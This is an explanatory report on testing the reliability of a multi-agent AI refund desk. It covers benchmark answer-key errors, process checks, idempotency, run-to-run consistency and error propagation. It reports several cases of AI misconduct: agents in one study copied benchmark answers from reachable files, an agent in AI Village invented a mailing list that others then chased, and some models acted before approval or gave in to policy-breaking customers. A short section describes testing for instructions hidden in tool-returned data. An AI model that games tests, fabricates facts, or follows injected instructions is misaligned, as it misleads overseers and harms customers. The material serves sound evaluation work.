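Rabanser and colleagues used only 26 of tau-bench's 50 airline tasks because Cuadron and colleagues had found errors in the other 24. The errors include incorrect answer keys, contradictory policies and ambiguous descriptions, according to Princeton University's *τ-bench (airline, original)*. A perfect agent marked wrong on all 24 tasks would score 52 per cent. On the 26 clean tasks, accuracy rose for every agent. The agents' stated confidence also matched their results better, because the faulty answer key had made some correct agents look overconfident.

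In *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) found errors in 25 of the 50 tasks in a separate check. Nine had answers that conflicted with the policy, eight had ambiguous instructions, and eight had database or grading errors. When they removed these tasks, the share of tasks that an agent completed in all five runs rose from 20.8 to 40.0 per cent, averaged across 13 agents.

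Removing half the tasks doubles any score if no agent passes the removed half, whether those tasks are broken or just hard. The two percentages imply that agents completed only about 1.6 per cent of the removed tasks in all five runs. Kirgis and colleagues used low success rates to find suspect tasks, so they might have removed some that were hard but valid. However, they checked each suspect task by hand, and later learned that Cuadron and colleagues had found many of the same faults, so most of the rise probably comes from removing broken tasks.

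One of these faults is in the later tau2-bench. A customer wants to cancel two reservations and asks what her other upcoming flights cost. The agent adds $402 and $306 and tells her $708. It fails because the answer key requires the answer to contain "1628", a total that includes the flights she is cancelling. Vaghasiya and colleagues report the case under retail, although it concerns an airline.

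Sierra has since corrected many tasks, but Yano and colleagues still found about 10 per cent of the airline and retail tasks invalid in the version they translated. They also found a scoring fault: the software treats an empty response or a malformed tool call as a technical error, retries up to three times, and then leaves the run out of the average. The small model Qwen3.5-4B gave empty responses in 75 of its 150 airline runs and still scored 93.3 per cent. When Yano and colleagues counted such runs as failures, it scored 28.7 per cent.

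The retailer should expect errors in its own answer key too. A manual review of *τ-Emotion-Bench* (2026) before its release found that 101 of 580 tasks needed correction. If just 2 per cent of the retailer's 2,000 answers were wrong, a perfect desk could appear to get 40 requests wrong and fail, because the pass mark allows only 20 errors.

Staff therefore need to read every failed run and a sample of the passes, because a wrong answer key can pass a run that issued a bad refund. Vaghasiya and colleagues compared official verdicts with those of human experts and found 11 errors in 112 tau2-bench retail tasks. Eight were good runs marked as failures, and three were bad runs marked as passes. For BFCL, 40 of 200 official verdicts differed from the experts'. Some of those runs had failed over punctuation or a record unrelated to the request. The lead researchers' company, CoreThink AI, has a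 competing benchmark, and they audited each existing benchmark with a single model, so the exact error rates may not hold elsewhere. Their review took 10.8 minutes per task. At that speed, the retailer could read 40 failures and 100 passes in about 25 hours.

A language model can grade the runs instead, and it won't fail one over punctuation. But Vaghasiya and colleagues ran one such benchmark 23 times with the same agent and got scores from 57.9 to 76.8 per cent. Some of that spread came from the agent and some from the grader, which wrote new criteria each time. They recommend using fixed checks for facts, such as whether the refund exists, and a model only for matters such as the tone of an email, without letting the model overturn a failed check.

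### A right result by a forbidden route

Suppose a customer claims $80 for a faulty kettle. The orchestrator skips the policy agent and sends the claim straight to the payments agent, which refunds $80. The policy agent reads the rules only afterwards and finds that the refund was due. The final database is correct, with one refund of the right amount on the right order. But the payments agent sent the money before the claim was checked, and the same sequence could later refund a customer who isn't entitled to it.

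Tau-bench's airline policy, reproduced in *Analyzing and Internalizing Complex Policy Documents for LLM Agents* (2025), similarly requires the agent to list the details of any booking change and get an explicit yes from the customer before making it. The final database can't show whether the agent asked.

*BizAgentBench* (Zhao, Tong and colleagues, 2026) is a benchmark designed to catch such violations. It has 50 tasks, 789 documents and 601 business tools, based on procedures from a large payments company with the confidential details rewritten. Some documents are out of date or apply to a different product, so the agent has to work out which rule governs the case.

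In one BizAgentBench example, an account holds $60 and must never fall below $20. The agent pays a $60 bill, which the payment tool accepts, and the balance falls to zero. Later refunds bring it back above $20. This run would pass a test that compared only end states, but it fails BizAgentBench, whose software checks the balance after every relevant change.

A run succeeds only if it passes all three sets of checks. Goal checks cover what the customer asked for, process checks cover rules the agent must follow along the way, such as approvals and minimum balances, and protection checks cover records the agent must leave alone. Zhao and colleagues recorded one passing solution for each task to prove that the task is possible, but an agent may take any other permitted route. Here are the results for four of the ten models, as percentages of runs.

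| Model | Goal | Process | Protection | All three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 64.0 | 96.0 | 98.0 | 64.0 |
| GPT-6 Sol | 64.7 | 94.7 | 100.0 | 61.3 |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 46.7 | 92.0 | 96.7 | 43.3 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 42.0 | 74.0 | 93.3 | 32.7 |

Claude Opus 5 had one run per task and the others had three, so its small lead over GPT-6 Sol is weak evidence. The drop for Qwen3.8-27B is more informative. It reached the goal in 63 of 150 runs but broke a rule in 14 of those, so more than a fifth of its apparent successes were invalid. In eight of the 14, it tried to act before approval and the software blocked the attempt. The retailer should count blocked attempts separately from violations that went through, because only violations that go through cost money, while blocked attempts show how much depends on the block.

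These scores don't predict how often a refund desk will fail, because the recorded solutions average 112 tool calls and the coffee machine refund needs only four. When Zhao and colleagues gave DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash the right documents, its score rose from 43.3 to 50.0 per cent, but when they put everything the customer knew into her opening message, it rose to 70.0. This finding probably applies to shorter tasks too, so the retailer should test whether the intake agent asks for missing facts, using customers who leave out the order number or mention the damage only when asked.

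### Testing the retailer's own tools

No public benchmark includes the retailer's version of `issue_refund`, so the retailer's developers have to write their own tests. For most faults, they can send the bad call directly to the retailer's software to see whether the software blocks it. They can also give the agent a request that might lead to that call and see how often the agent proposes it.

**Boundary values** are the amounts and dates on either side of a limit. A first refund of $200.00 should go through without approval, while $200.01 should wait for a reviewer. If the desk has already refunded $120 on an order, another $80.00 should go through and $80.01 should wait. A claim made 30 days after delivery qualifies, but one made after 31 days doesn't. The software must also refuse zero and negative amounts, since a refund of minus $240 might charge the customer.

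**Missing fields** should lead the software to reject the call and the agent to ask the customer for the details rather than guess. The payment tasks in *CRM-Agent-Bench* (2026) include missing details, amounts of zero or less, frozen accounts and insufficient funds. A rejected payment must also leave the business records unchanged. At the refund desk, a tester would check that a refused refund hasn't marked the order as refunded or sent the customer a confirmation.

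**Misleading descriptions** are harder to find because the developers know what they meant. The retailer can ask someone who hasn't seen the code to read the description of `issue_refund` and predict what ten calls will do. If any prediction is wrong, the description needs fixing. Testers can also add a second tool with a similar description, such as one that issues store credit, and count how often the agent confuses the two. Suppliers' tools need the same scrutiny. *τ^τ-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for building agents, has 53 tasks, including 10 in which the developer has to discover faults planted in the client's interface.

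**Changed schemas** cause trouble when a supplier updates its service. Rabanser and colleagues changed names and data formats in their tests, and most models did nearly as well as before, though they caution that they tried only some of the changes an agent may meet. A renamed field is fairly safe because the old call usually fails at once. It's worse if `amount` keeps its name but changes from dollars to cents, because every call still fits the schema, so the test must check how much money moved. The software can also compare each tool's definition with the approved version and suspend the tool if they differ, but this may miss a change in meaning that leaves the definition the same.

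**Instructions hidden in returned data** can come from anyone who can write text that a tool later returns, such as a customer who fills in a delivery note. The model receives that text in the same context as the retailer's instructions and may follow it. A tester can put a harmless instruction in the delivery note of a test order and see whether the agent makes a call the customer never requested. She should also check that the software would block a harmful call if the agent made one.

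Customers can also argue openly for something the policy forbids. Kirgis and colleagues examined 13 airline tasks in which the simulated customer pushed for an exception. GPT-4 Turbo and Gemini 2.5 Flash each succeeded in all five runs on about the same share of tasks, but GPT-4 Turbo was roughly four times as likely to give in to the customer. Both are old models, but the difference shows why the retailer should report results for attempts at persuasion separately from those for ordinary requests.

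### Why a repeated call must not pay twice

An operation is idempotent if repeating it has no further effect. Marking an order as "refunded" is idempotent, but sending $240 is not unless the developers make it so. According to InfoQ, practitioners who discussed Stripe's benchmark said that many agent evaluations miss production concerns such as idempotency.

The need comes from timeouts. The retailer's software sends a refund request and gets no reply for 30 seconds. The request may never have arrived, or the service may have paid the customer and its reply got lost. The software can't tell which happened from the missing reply alone. If it gives up, the customer may get nothing, but if it tries again, she may be refunded twice, for a total of $480.

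Developers solve this with an idempotency key, an identifier sent with the request. The payment service stores the key with the result. If a second request arrives with the same key, the service returns the stored result instead of sending the money again, so the software can retry safely.

The key has to identify the refund rather than the attempt to issue it. If the software uses the identifier of the model's tool call as the key, the customer gets $240 only once when the framework resends the same call. But if the model receives a timeout message and writes a new call, the new call has a different identifier and the service pays again. If the key is the order number alone, a customer who returns two items from one order would get only the first refund. A claim number that the software assigns once to each returned item avoids both problems.

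This choice also affects the batch error in the retailer's risk assessment. Random keys stored only in the framework's record of completed refunds would be lost with that record, and the framework would create new ones. If the framework can rebuild the keys from claim numbers in the order database, the payment service will recognise all 833 repeated refunds, provided the service still has the old keys. Some services delete keys after a set time, so the retailer has to know how long its payment service keeps them.

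To test this, the developers let the payment service complete a refund and then discard its reply. They also send two identical requests at once, restart the framework halfway through a batch, and reuse a key with a different amount, which the service should reject. After each test they count the refunds in the payment service's ledger, since the agent may report one refund when the customer has received two. `send_email` needs the same protection, although a duplicate confirmation does much less harm than a duplicate $240 refund.

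## Does the system behave the same way on every run and in every context?

If the retailer runs each of its 2,000 past requests once, it learns only how many the refund desk got wrong that day. Testers have to repeat the runs without changing anything to find out whether the desk would get the same ones wrong tomorrow. They then have to change one thing at a time to find out whether a claim that succeeds in tidy English would also succeed in a hurried message with two typos.

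### Why the same input can give different runs

A language model produces text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. It calculates a score for every possible next token, and the software around it picks one, partly at random. A setting called temperature controls how random the choice is. Even at temperature zero, where the software always takes the token with the highest score, the same input often gives different outputs in practice.

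Part of the reason is rounding. Suppose a computer keeps only three significant digits. Adding 1,000 + 4 + 4 from left to right gives 1,000, because the computer rounds 1,004 down each time. Adding the two fours first gives 1,008, which it rounds to 1,010. The chips that run language models keep more digits, but the order of addition still affects the last ones, and that order can change with the batch size, which is the number of requests a server processes together. Willison (2025) quotes researchers at Thinking Machines Lab, who concluded that nearly all hosted models vary mainly because the load on the server changes, and the batch size changes with it. When two tokens have almost equal scores, a tiny difference can determine which one the model picks, and everything it writes afterwards builds on that choice.

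Morph's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2026), a blog post from a company that sells code-editing models, reports 80 different outputs in 1,000 identical runs. Using calculations that don't depend on the batch size made all the outputs match, but added about 34 per cent overhead. A retailer that rents its model from a supplier can't make that change itself. It may not be able to set the temperature either, because suppliers don't offer that setting for reasoning models, which work through a problem before they answer.

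Small differences add up over an agent's steps. The coffee machine refund took four tool calls and three handoffs. If each of those seven steps had a 3 per cent chance (an invented figure) of departing from the usual route, about 19 per cent of runs would depart from it at least once. Most of those runs might still end in the right refund, but a tester can't assume that they do.

### Two systems that succeed 90 per cent of the time

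Testers use two measures for repeated runs. Pass@k is the probability that at least one of k runs of a task succeeds, and pass^k is the probability that all k succeed. If runs are independent and each succeeds with probability p, then pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k and pass^k = p^k. Testers calculate either measure for each task, then average it over all tasks.

Here are two systems with the same average success.

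| System | Average success | pass@8 | pass^8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always fails the same tenth of tasks | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| Fails every task one time in ten, at random | 0.90 | Above 0.999 | 0.43 |

Pass@k suits a programmer who can generate eight versions of a program and keep one that passes her tests. But the refund desk can't issue eight refunds and keep the best, and eight customers with the same cracked coffee machine all expect the same answer. The random system scores almost perfectly on pass@k, yet there is a 57 per cent chance that it gives at least one of those eight customers a wrong answer.

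The system that always fails on the same tenth of requests is easier to manage if staff can recognise those requests, as with the gift-card orders earlier. With the system that fails at random, they would have to check all 1,000 daily requests to catch the 100 errors.

Repetition can reduce random failures. If the software ran the random system three times on each claim, without making any payments, and took the majority decision, it would be right 97.2 per cent of the time. The system with fixed failures would give the same wrong answer all three times. So if nobody can tell in advance which tenth of claims the fixed system will get wrong, the random system may be the better one to start from.

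Measuring pass^k takes at least k runs per task. The best estimate is the share of all possible groups of k completed runs that contain no failure. With four successes in five runs, six of the ten possible pairs contain no failure, so the estimate of pass^2 is 0.60. Squaring the success rate of 0.8 would give 0.64, which is slightly too high. A problem can also go undetected in five runs, because a task that fails one time in ten will succeed five times in a row 59 per cent of the time.

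Toloka's *Agents don't have a capability problem. They have a comprehension problem* reports that GPT-5.5, the best of 18 models, completed 52 per cent of routine business tasks in all five runs. Its average success rate could be anywhere from 52 per cent, if the other tasks always fail, to about 88 per cent, if every task has the same chance of success. Toloka wrote the benchmark and hasn't published its tasks, so outsiders can't check how many failures come from errors in the answer key. The retailer should ask for both average success and pass^k, since neither can replace the other.

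### A study that borrows from safety engineering

The broadest measurements of this kind come from Rabanser and colleagues at Princeton. They found four recurring concerns in how engineers define reliability in aviation, nuclear power, cars and industrial control. A system should behave the same way under the same conditions, keep working when conditions change, fail in ways people can anticipate, and do limited harm when it fails. US aviation rules, for example, require flight-critical software to run deterministically and set a target of at most one catastrophic failure per billion flight hours.

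Engineers usually define reliability as the probability that a system works without failure for a stated period under stated conditions. Rabanser and colleagues argue that nobody can yet calculate this probability for agents, because there is no agreed definition of failure (an agent can reach the right result by an unsafe route) and no fixed list of the demands an agent will face. They offer twelve measurements as a working substitute. The probability would be easier to calculate for a refund desk than for a general-purpose agent, because the retailer has records of past requests and a written policy.

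The final version of the study, published at the machine learning conference ICML in 2026, covers 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, one more than the preprint. The models date from March 2024 to May 2026. Each ran as an agent on the 26 tau-bench airline tasks that have sound answer keys, and on 165 tasks from GAIA, a benchmark for general assistants. GAIA questions require browsing the web, using files and reasoning in several steps. According to Princeton's *Benchmark*, each question has one verifiable answer, which a program checks by exact match.

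Rabanser and colleagues had every agent attempt each task five times, at temperature zero where the supplier allowed it. They then had GPT-4o rewrite each task in five ways, injected faults into 20 per cent of calls, and changed the names and formats of the data. To measure predictability, they also asked the agent at the end of each task how confident it was.

The airline sample is small enough that one task is almost 4 per cent of the total, and a single awkward customer may explain a small difference between two agents. Each benchmark also used only one kind of surrounding software, and the same models might perform differently with another kind.

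### Scoring repeated runs

Outcome consistency measures whether an agent gets the same result, success or failure, each time it attempts the same task. If p is the share of runs that succeeded, the score for one task is (2p − 1)², and the agent's score is the average over all tasks. Five successes in five runs give a score of 1, four give 0.36, and three give 0.04.

The preprint used a different formula, which turned out to be wrong. Princeton's *Methodology* gives it as 1 − s² / (p(1 − p)), where s² is the sample variance of the results, omitting a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. Four successes and one failure, scored as 1, 1, 1, 1 and 0, have an average p = 0.8. The squared differences from this average are 0.04 four times and 0.64 once, which add up to 0.80. Dividing that sum by one less than the number of runs gives s² = 0.80 / 4 = 0.20. The denominator is 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.16,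 so the score is 1 − 0.20 / 0.16 = −0.25, which the software clipped to 0.

Three successes in five also give −0.25, as does any other mixed result. The preprint's score therefore measured only the share of tasks on which all five runs agreed, so an agent that failed one run in five looked as erratic as one that failed two.

The corrected formula changes both the variance and the denominator. It divides by the number of runs, giving a variance of 0.80 / 5 = 0.16, and then divides that by 0.25, the largest possible variance for pass-or-fail results. The score is 1 − 0.16 / 0.25 = 0.36, which equals (2 × 0.8 − 1)². If only the variance had changed, every mixed result would still score 0, because 0.16 / 0.16 is 1. According to Princeton's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker*, a website with the updated results, four readers found the error independently.

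The new score describes the five runs that took place, but it somewhat overestimates future consistency. An agent with a 50% chance of success on each run should score 0 in the long run, but with five runs per task it would score 0.20 on average, because on some tasks four or all five runs would have the same result by chance. To estimate future consistency, one can keep the sample variance, divide it by 0.25 and subtract the result from 1. Four successes in five runs then give 1 − 0.20 / 0.25 = 0.20 instead of 0.36.

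An agent that fails every run also scores 1 for outcome consistency, so the retailer has to read the score alongside accuracy. The least accurate agent on Princeton's tracker succeeded on 16.7 per cent of tasks but scored 0.80 for outcome consistency, which was higher than ten of the 14 more accurate agents.

### When may the path vary?

Rabanser and colleagues also compare the paths an agent takes on different runs. One of their measures is based on how often each action occurs, regardless of order. For every pair of runs, they calculate the Jensen-Shannon divergence, which is 0 when both runs use the tools in the same proportions and 1 when they have no tool in common. The score is 1 minus the average divergence.

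The other measure depends on order. It counts the insertions, deletions and replacements needed to turn one run's list of actions into the other's, and divides by the length of the longer list. The score is again 1 minus the average.

Suppose one run of the refund desk calls `look_up_order`, `read_policy`, `issue_refund` and `send_email`, and another sends the email before the refund. Both runs call each tool once, so the mix of actions scores 1. Turning one sequence into the other takes two replacements out of four actions, so the order scores 0.5. The lower order score is worth investigating, because a customer may receive a confirmation for a refund that then fails.

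But a run that reads the policy before looking up the order also scores 0.5 against the usual one, so the measure can't distinguish this harmless swap from a harmful one. The retailer should instead write down which actions must come before which others. The desk must look up the order and read the policy before issuing a refund, and must issue the refund before confirming it. If each of the four tools runs once, there are 24 possible sequences, and only two satisfy these rules. The software can enforce them by blocking `issue_refund` until both lookups have succeeded. The consistency score is still useful for picking out unusual runs for staff to read.

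More variety is acceptable where an agent has to search for a solution. Rabanser and colleagues point out that an agent with several routes may cope better with an obstacle, and that a brainstorming tool would be no use if it gave identical ideas every time. They allow users to leave path consistency out of the total. A fixed order makes more sense when an auditor has to compare thousands of cases or someone needs to reverse the steps. In those cases, developers should write the order into code instead of relying on an orchestrator with 363 possible routes to choose the same one each time.

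Cost can vary even when the path looks sensible. To score resource consistency, the study calculates the coefficient of variation (the standard deviation divided by the mean) for measures such as cost, time and number of calls, averages the results, and takes e to the power of minus that average. If five runs of one refund cost 4, 4, 4, 4 and 9 cents (invented figures), the mean is 5 cents and the standard deviation is 2 cents. The coefficient is therefore 0.4, and the score for cost alone is e^−0.4, or 0.67.

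The paper's appendix includes only successful runs in the calculation, while Princeton's description of the method includes all runs. The choice affects the result because a run costs little when the agent gives up early. The retailer should calculate it both ways, since it also pays for failed runs.

The overall consistency score weights outcome, path (the average of the two path measures) and resources equally.

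### Rewording, new formats and faults

Robustness compares accuracy under changed conditions with normal accuracy:

robustness = accuracy after the change / normal accuracy, with a maximum of 1.

Rabanser and colleagues divide an agent's success rate under changed conditions by its normal success rate, so an agent that succeeds on 80 per cent of tasks normally and on 72 per cent after rewording scores 0.90. They calculate separate scores for rewording, changed formats and faults, then average the three.

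The ratio can hide changes in individual decisions. If a desk decides 36 of 40 refund claims correctly both before and after rewording, the ratio is 1, even if the four claims it gets wrong after rewording are all different from the four it got wrong before. The rewording would then have changed the decision for eight customers. The retailer should compare the results claim by claim and count the decisions that changed.

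The faults injected into 20 per cent of calls were also mostly temporary. According to the study's pseudocode, the test software retried each faulty call up to three times, with a 30, 50 and then 70 per cent chance of recovery. Only 2.1 per cent of calls (0.2 × 0.7 × 0.5 × 0.3) ended in a lasting fault. A run with four calls would have about an 8 per cent chance of at least one, so an agent that gave up at every lasting fault would still keep about 92 per cent of its normal accuracy. High scores on this test are therefore weak evidence that an agent can handle a payment service that stays down for an hour, and the retailer has to simulate that outage itself.

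### What the 15 agents scored

The figures below combine both benchmarks, using the updated results from Princeton.

| Measure | Lowest agent | Average of 15 | Highest agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 0.17 | 0.55 | 0.80 |
| Outcome consistency | 0.55 | 0.73 | 0.87 |
| Path: mix of actions | 0.77 | 0.84 | 0.90 |
| Path: order of actions | 0.58 | 0.70 | 0.78 |
| Resource consistency | 0.68 | 0.74 | 0.81 |
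| Robustness to faults | 0.81 | 0.97 | 1.00 |
| Robustness to changed formats | 0.82 | 0.95 | 1.00 |
| Robustness to rewording | 0.76 | 0.86 | 0.96 |

Agents chose a similar mix of actions from run to run, but the order of those actions varied more. Their use of resources also varied a lot, with scores of 0.68 to 0.81 corresponding to a standard deviation of roughly 20 to 40 per cent of the mean. A retailer that budgets for the average cost of a run should expect many runs to cost noticeably more.

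Rewording hurt performance more than faults or new formats did, partly because the fault test was mild. The loss from rewording still matters in practice, because customers don't phrase complaints the way developers do. On tau-bench, rewording had little effect on most of the leading models. Several lost much more on GAIA, where a slightly different reading of the question can lead an agent to run a different web search. The refund desk is more like tau-bench than GAIA.

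Larger models were often no more consistent than smaller ones, and sometimes less. Rabanser and colleagues suggest that larger models vary more between runs because they have more ways to solve a problem. Consistency also depends on the type of task. Princeton's *Agent* page for GPT-5.5 gives a consistency of 0.84 on one benchmark and 0.61 on the other, so a supplier's score from one kind of work is a poor guide to consistency on another.

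Rabanser and colleagues conclude that reliability has improved only slightly over 24 months while accuracy has risen steadily. They found moderate reliability gains on tau-bench and almost none on GAIA, where GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 were more accurate than their predecessors but no more reliable.

This gap is hard to judge because accuracy and reliability scores start from different levels. Accuracy can start near zero, but a poor agent can already score 0.80 on consistency by failing every time, and close to 1 on robustness because it has little accuracy to lose. Reliability therefore has less room to rise. The four agents with accuracy above 74 per cent also had the four highest outcome consistency scores, from 0.81 to 0.87, so the corrected figures show some progress among the most accurate agents. Even at 0.87, outcomes still vary a good deal for a system that sends money without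 review.

Another problem with the preprint's GAIA results was that agents could reach a file containing the correct answers, and in many cases they went straight to websites that host copies of the benchmark. An agent that copies the answer every time looks both accurate and consistent. Princeton blocked these routes before producing the updated results. The retailer should likewise keep the answer key for its 2,000 past requests where the desk's tools can't reach it.

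A reviewer on PREreview, a site for public reviews of preprints, objected that the study weights its measures equally without explaining how users should choose other weights. The reviewer notes that in finance a broken rule costs far more than an unpredictable bill. The refund desk can set one pass mark for decisions that change between runs and another for cost, instead of using a combined score.

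### Why rule violations stay out of the average

The overall reliability score averages consistency, predictability and robustness but excludes safety. Rabanser and colleagues calculate the safety score as 1 − (share of tasks with a violation × average severity of those violations). A low-severity violation counts as 0.25, a medium one 0.5 and a high one 1.

One agent on the tracker broke a rule in 6 per cent of tasks, with an average severity of 0.53, so its safety score was 1 − 0.06 × 0.53, or 0.97. Its overall reliability was 0.86, and would have risen to 0.89 if Princeton had averaged safety in with the other three scores. If the refund desk's agent handled 1,000 requests a day at the same 6 per cent rate, it would break a rule in 60 of them.

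Rabanser and colleagues leave safety out of their average because severe violations are rare and an average would hide them. They recommend a hard constraint against any decline in safety, much as the retailer set a separate limit for disclosed addresses. Recent models broke fewer rules than older ones, and most violations were of low or moderate severity.

The severity ratings may be unreliable because GPT-4o assigned them and, as the PREreview reviewer points out, nobody has established how well it judges harm. The study also converts the ratings to weights leniently. GPT-4o is told to rate exposure of personal data as high severity, at 6 to 8 on a ten-point scale, but the study counts scores in that range as medium, with a weight of 0.5. A retailer that considers a leaked home address unacceptable should count such leaks directly.

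### A test matrix for the refund desk

To test "every context", the retailer can list conditions that should not affect a refund. In this example with invented numbers, the tester takes 40 past claims with known answers, runs each one five times under normal conditions, and then changes one condition at a time.

| Context | Settings to compare | What should stay the same |
|---|---|---|
| Wording | Tidy message, typos and abbreviations, long story, one-line demand | Decision and amount |
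| Language | English, Spanish, Mandarin | Decision and amount, with an email the customer can read |
| Customer type | New customer, regular customer, business buyer | Decision, unless the policy treats them differently |
| Length of conversation | Claim in message 1, 10 or 40 | Decision and order number |
| Order of data | Items and policy rules listed forwards or backwards | Item refunded and rule applied |
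| Time of day | Quiet night, Monday noon, just before midnight | Decision, and cost within budget |
| Model version | Current, proposed | Decision, apart from errors the new version corrects |

Testing every combination would take 1,296 settings and 259,200 runs. Changing one condition at a time takes 14 settings and 2,800 runs, about as many as the desk handles in three days, but it will miss faults that appear only when two conditions occur together, such as a long conversation in Spanish. To catch these, software testers choose combinations so that every pair of conditions occurs at least once. That requires at least 12 settings here, because there are 12 pairs of wording and language and each setting covers only one of them.

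The retailer should report the worst setting as well as the average. If the desk is right 99 per cent of the time in 13 settings and 80 per cent of the time in a 14th, Spanish, the average is 97.6 per cent, even though one Spanish-speaking customer in five gets a wrong decision.

A model can generate reworded versions of a test prompt, but a person has to check that each one keeps the same task and difficulty. One of the study's original questions asks for the population of the capital of the country where the Eiffel Tower stands. A rewritten version mentions France and asks for the population of Paris, so the system no longer has to work out the country or its capital. At the refund desk, a rewrite that drops "arrived cracked" would change the correct decision, and one that adds the order number would make the claim easier to handle.

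**Language.** Rabanser and colleagues include translations in their definition of robustness, but their rewriting instructions only vary the style, so their results don't show how well agents work in other languages. The tau-bench scores given earlier show that a strong model can handle such tasks well in Japanese, but not how much changing the language affects performance, because the English scores came from different models. The retailer needs to test the same model on the same claims in each language, with a fluent speaker checking the translations. It should also test number and date formats. Many German speakers write 1.200 for twelve hundred, and "03/04" can mean 3 April or 4 March, which could decide whether a claim falls within 30 days.

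**Customer type.** The tester keeps the facts of the case the same and changes the customer's name, tone or purchase history. If the decision changes because of a detail the policy doesn't mention, the desk is treating customers unequally, even if its overall accuracy looks fine.

**Length of conversation.** In 2023 Microsoft's Bing Chat invented facts and sometimes became hostile during long conversations, so Microsoft limited their length. Rabanser and colleagues cite this as an example of behaviour worsening within a session, but it involved a much older model, and they leave long sessions to future research. Their closest evidence comes from GAIA's harder tasks, which need longer plans. Most models' resource use became less predictable on these tasks, while outcome consistency improved for some models and declined for others.

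Forgetting a fact is a different fault from never collecting it. Failure to collect facts limited DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash's performance on BizAgentBench. To test for forgetting, the tester has the customer give the order number in her first message and then talk about something else for 40 messages.

**Order of data.** If a customer has bought two coffee machines, the desk should refund the broken one no matter which purchase `look_up_order` lists first. The tester can also reverse the order of the policy rules, in case the policy agent tends to apply the first rule that roughly fits.

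Server load can change a model's output, so the tester should spread the repeated runs over a week and across different times of day. Five runs in the same quiet minute may give more similar results than five customers would get on a Monday. With runs just before and after midnight, the tester can also check whether the desk counts the 30 days in the customer's time zone or the server's.

**Model version.** Suppose the current model gets 970 of 1,000 past claims right and its replacement gets 980. The replacement might have corrected 25 old errors and made 15 new ones. Staff should read those 15 claims before the retailer switches, because they already send the current model's problem cases to a person, but nobody is watching for the new errors.

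## How do errors spread between agents, and can they be contained?

At the refund desk, one agent's wrong result usually becomes the next agent's input. The payments agent can do its own job perfectly and still send $240 to a customer owed $120, because the finding it received was wrong. So the retailer has to know both how often each agent errs and what the other agents do with the error.

### How an error travels

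Suppose a customer writes that her coffee machine arrived cracked and that a shop assistant has already given her $120 in store credit. The orchestrator passes this on as "coffee machine arrived cracked, customer wants refund". The summary is true but omits the credit, so the payments agent refunds the full $240. *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) treats this loss of information as a drawback of any multi-agent design. A single agent has the whole history, while a team has to compress it into messages.

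An agent can also accept a wrong output that it could have checked. If the customer owns two coffee machines and the intake agent picks the older one, the policy agent applies the right rule to the wrong order and refuses a valid claim. *Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes a similar case from a forecasting experiment, in which the later stages of a pipeline produced a confident probability without checking whether the evidence from earlier stages had any substance.

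If the retailer adds a second agent to review the first one's work, the reviewer may make the same mistakes. Suppose the policy agent reads a delivery date of "03/04" as 4 March when it means 3 April. A reviewer running the same model will probably misread it too, and its agreement will look like confirmation. In their 2025 report, Reid and colleagues call this monoculture collapse. They distinguish it from conformity bias, where agents reinforce one another's errors instead of judging independently. The forecasting experiment also included a case of conformity, in which criticism from peers suppressed a correct minority view. Hiding the first agent's answer from the reviewer prevents conformity, but it doesn't stop both agents from misreading the date.

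Errors last longest when an agent stores them. Suppose the intake agent writes "gold member, 60-day returns" in a customer's record, although the retailer has no gold membership. The next time the customer makes a claim, the policy agent treats the note as fact. Asterisk's *What To Expect When You’re Expecting (A World of Multi-Agent Systems)* explains that such an error is hard to remove because the evidence needed to check it gets lost. Within a session, an agent can compare a doubtful statement with its log of actions, but after several rounds of summarising, only the conclusion is left for the next agent to use.

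### The contact list that never existed

This happened in the AI Village, a project in which AI Digest gives several AI agents their own computers, internet access and a group chat. On 15 May 2025 the organisers gave the agents the goal of writing a story and celebrating it with 100 people in person.

According to AI Digest's *Season 2 Recap*, the agent running OpenAI's o3 invented a 93-person mailing list and told another agent, Sonnet, to look it up. Sonnet created an empty file called "RESONANCE-Mailing-List-Export-93". All four agents then spent four days trying to recover the list, and kept searching after several people told them it had never existed. Eventually a third agent, Opus, tried to rebuild the list from its own mailbox and got the addresses of the agents and the helpdesk.

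The party did take place, after 33 days and with about 25 guests, according to AI Digest's project timeline. A language model wrote that summary, and AI Digest warns that it may contain inaccuracies.

The empty file probably did more damage than the original invention because it turned a passing claim in a chat into a named object with a specific number in it, which the agents could look for. People objected only in the chat, so the file stayed where it was. At the refund desk, someone who finds the false gold membership should therefore delete it from the record as well as tell the agents. Better still, the software could accept a membership status only from the membership database. This single case from 2025 shows that an obvious correction may fail, but not how often agents behave this way.

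### Four steps at 95 per cent

Suppose the retailer tests four agents separately, each with correct inputs, and each handles 95 per cent of requests correctly (an invented figure, much worse than the desk's own). If their errors are independent and nobody corrects them, the chain handles about 81.5 per cent of requests correctly (0.95⁴), so about 185 out of 1,000 go wrong.

That is close to the worst case. If the four agents never fail on the same request, their errors add up to 20 per cent and the chain gets 80 per cent of requests right. If they all fail on the same 5 per cent, it gets 95 per cent right. Real requests differ in difficulty, so the result should lie somewhere in between.

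Correcting errors after each step also helps. If a check repairs 60 per cent of the errors and introduces no new ones, the error rate per step falls from 5 to 2 per cent, and the chain is right 92 per cent of the time.

When agents tend to make errors on the same claims, a chain of agents fails less often, but a reviewing agent catches fewer errors. Suppose the policy agent and a reviewing agent are each wrong on 50 claims in 1,000. If their errors are independent, both are wrong on only 2.5 claims on average. If the reviewer is wrong on half of the claims that the policy agent gets wrong, it misses 25 errors, ten times as many.

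*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measured how often two models chose the same wrong answer to multiple-choice questions that both got wrong. It used answers from two public leaderboards, one with 71 models and 14,042 questions and the other with 349 models and 12,032 questions. On the first leaderboard, the two models chose the same wrong answer about 60 per cent of the time, compared with 33 per cent if they had picked at random among the wrong answers. On the second, they did so 42 per cent of the time, compared with 13 per cent by chance.

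Models from the same company agreed more often in their errors, and so did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies. Faulty answer keys may explain part of this, because two good models that both answer correctly will seem to share an error if the key is wrong. But a few faulty keys are unlikely to explain a gap of this size.

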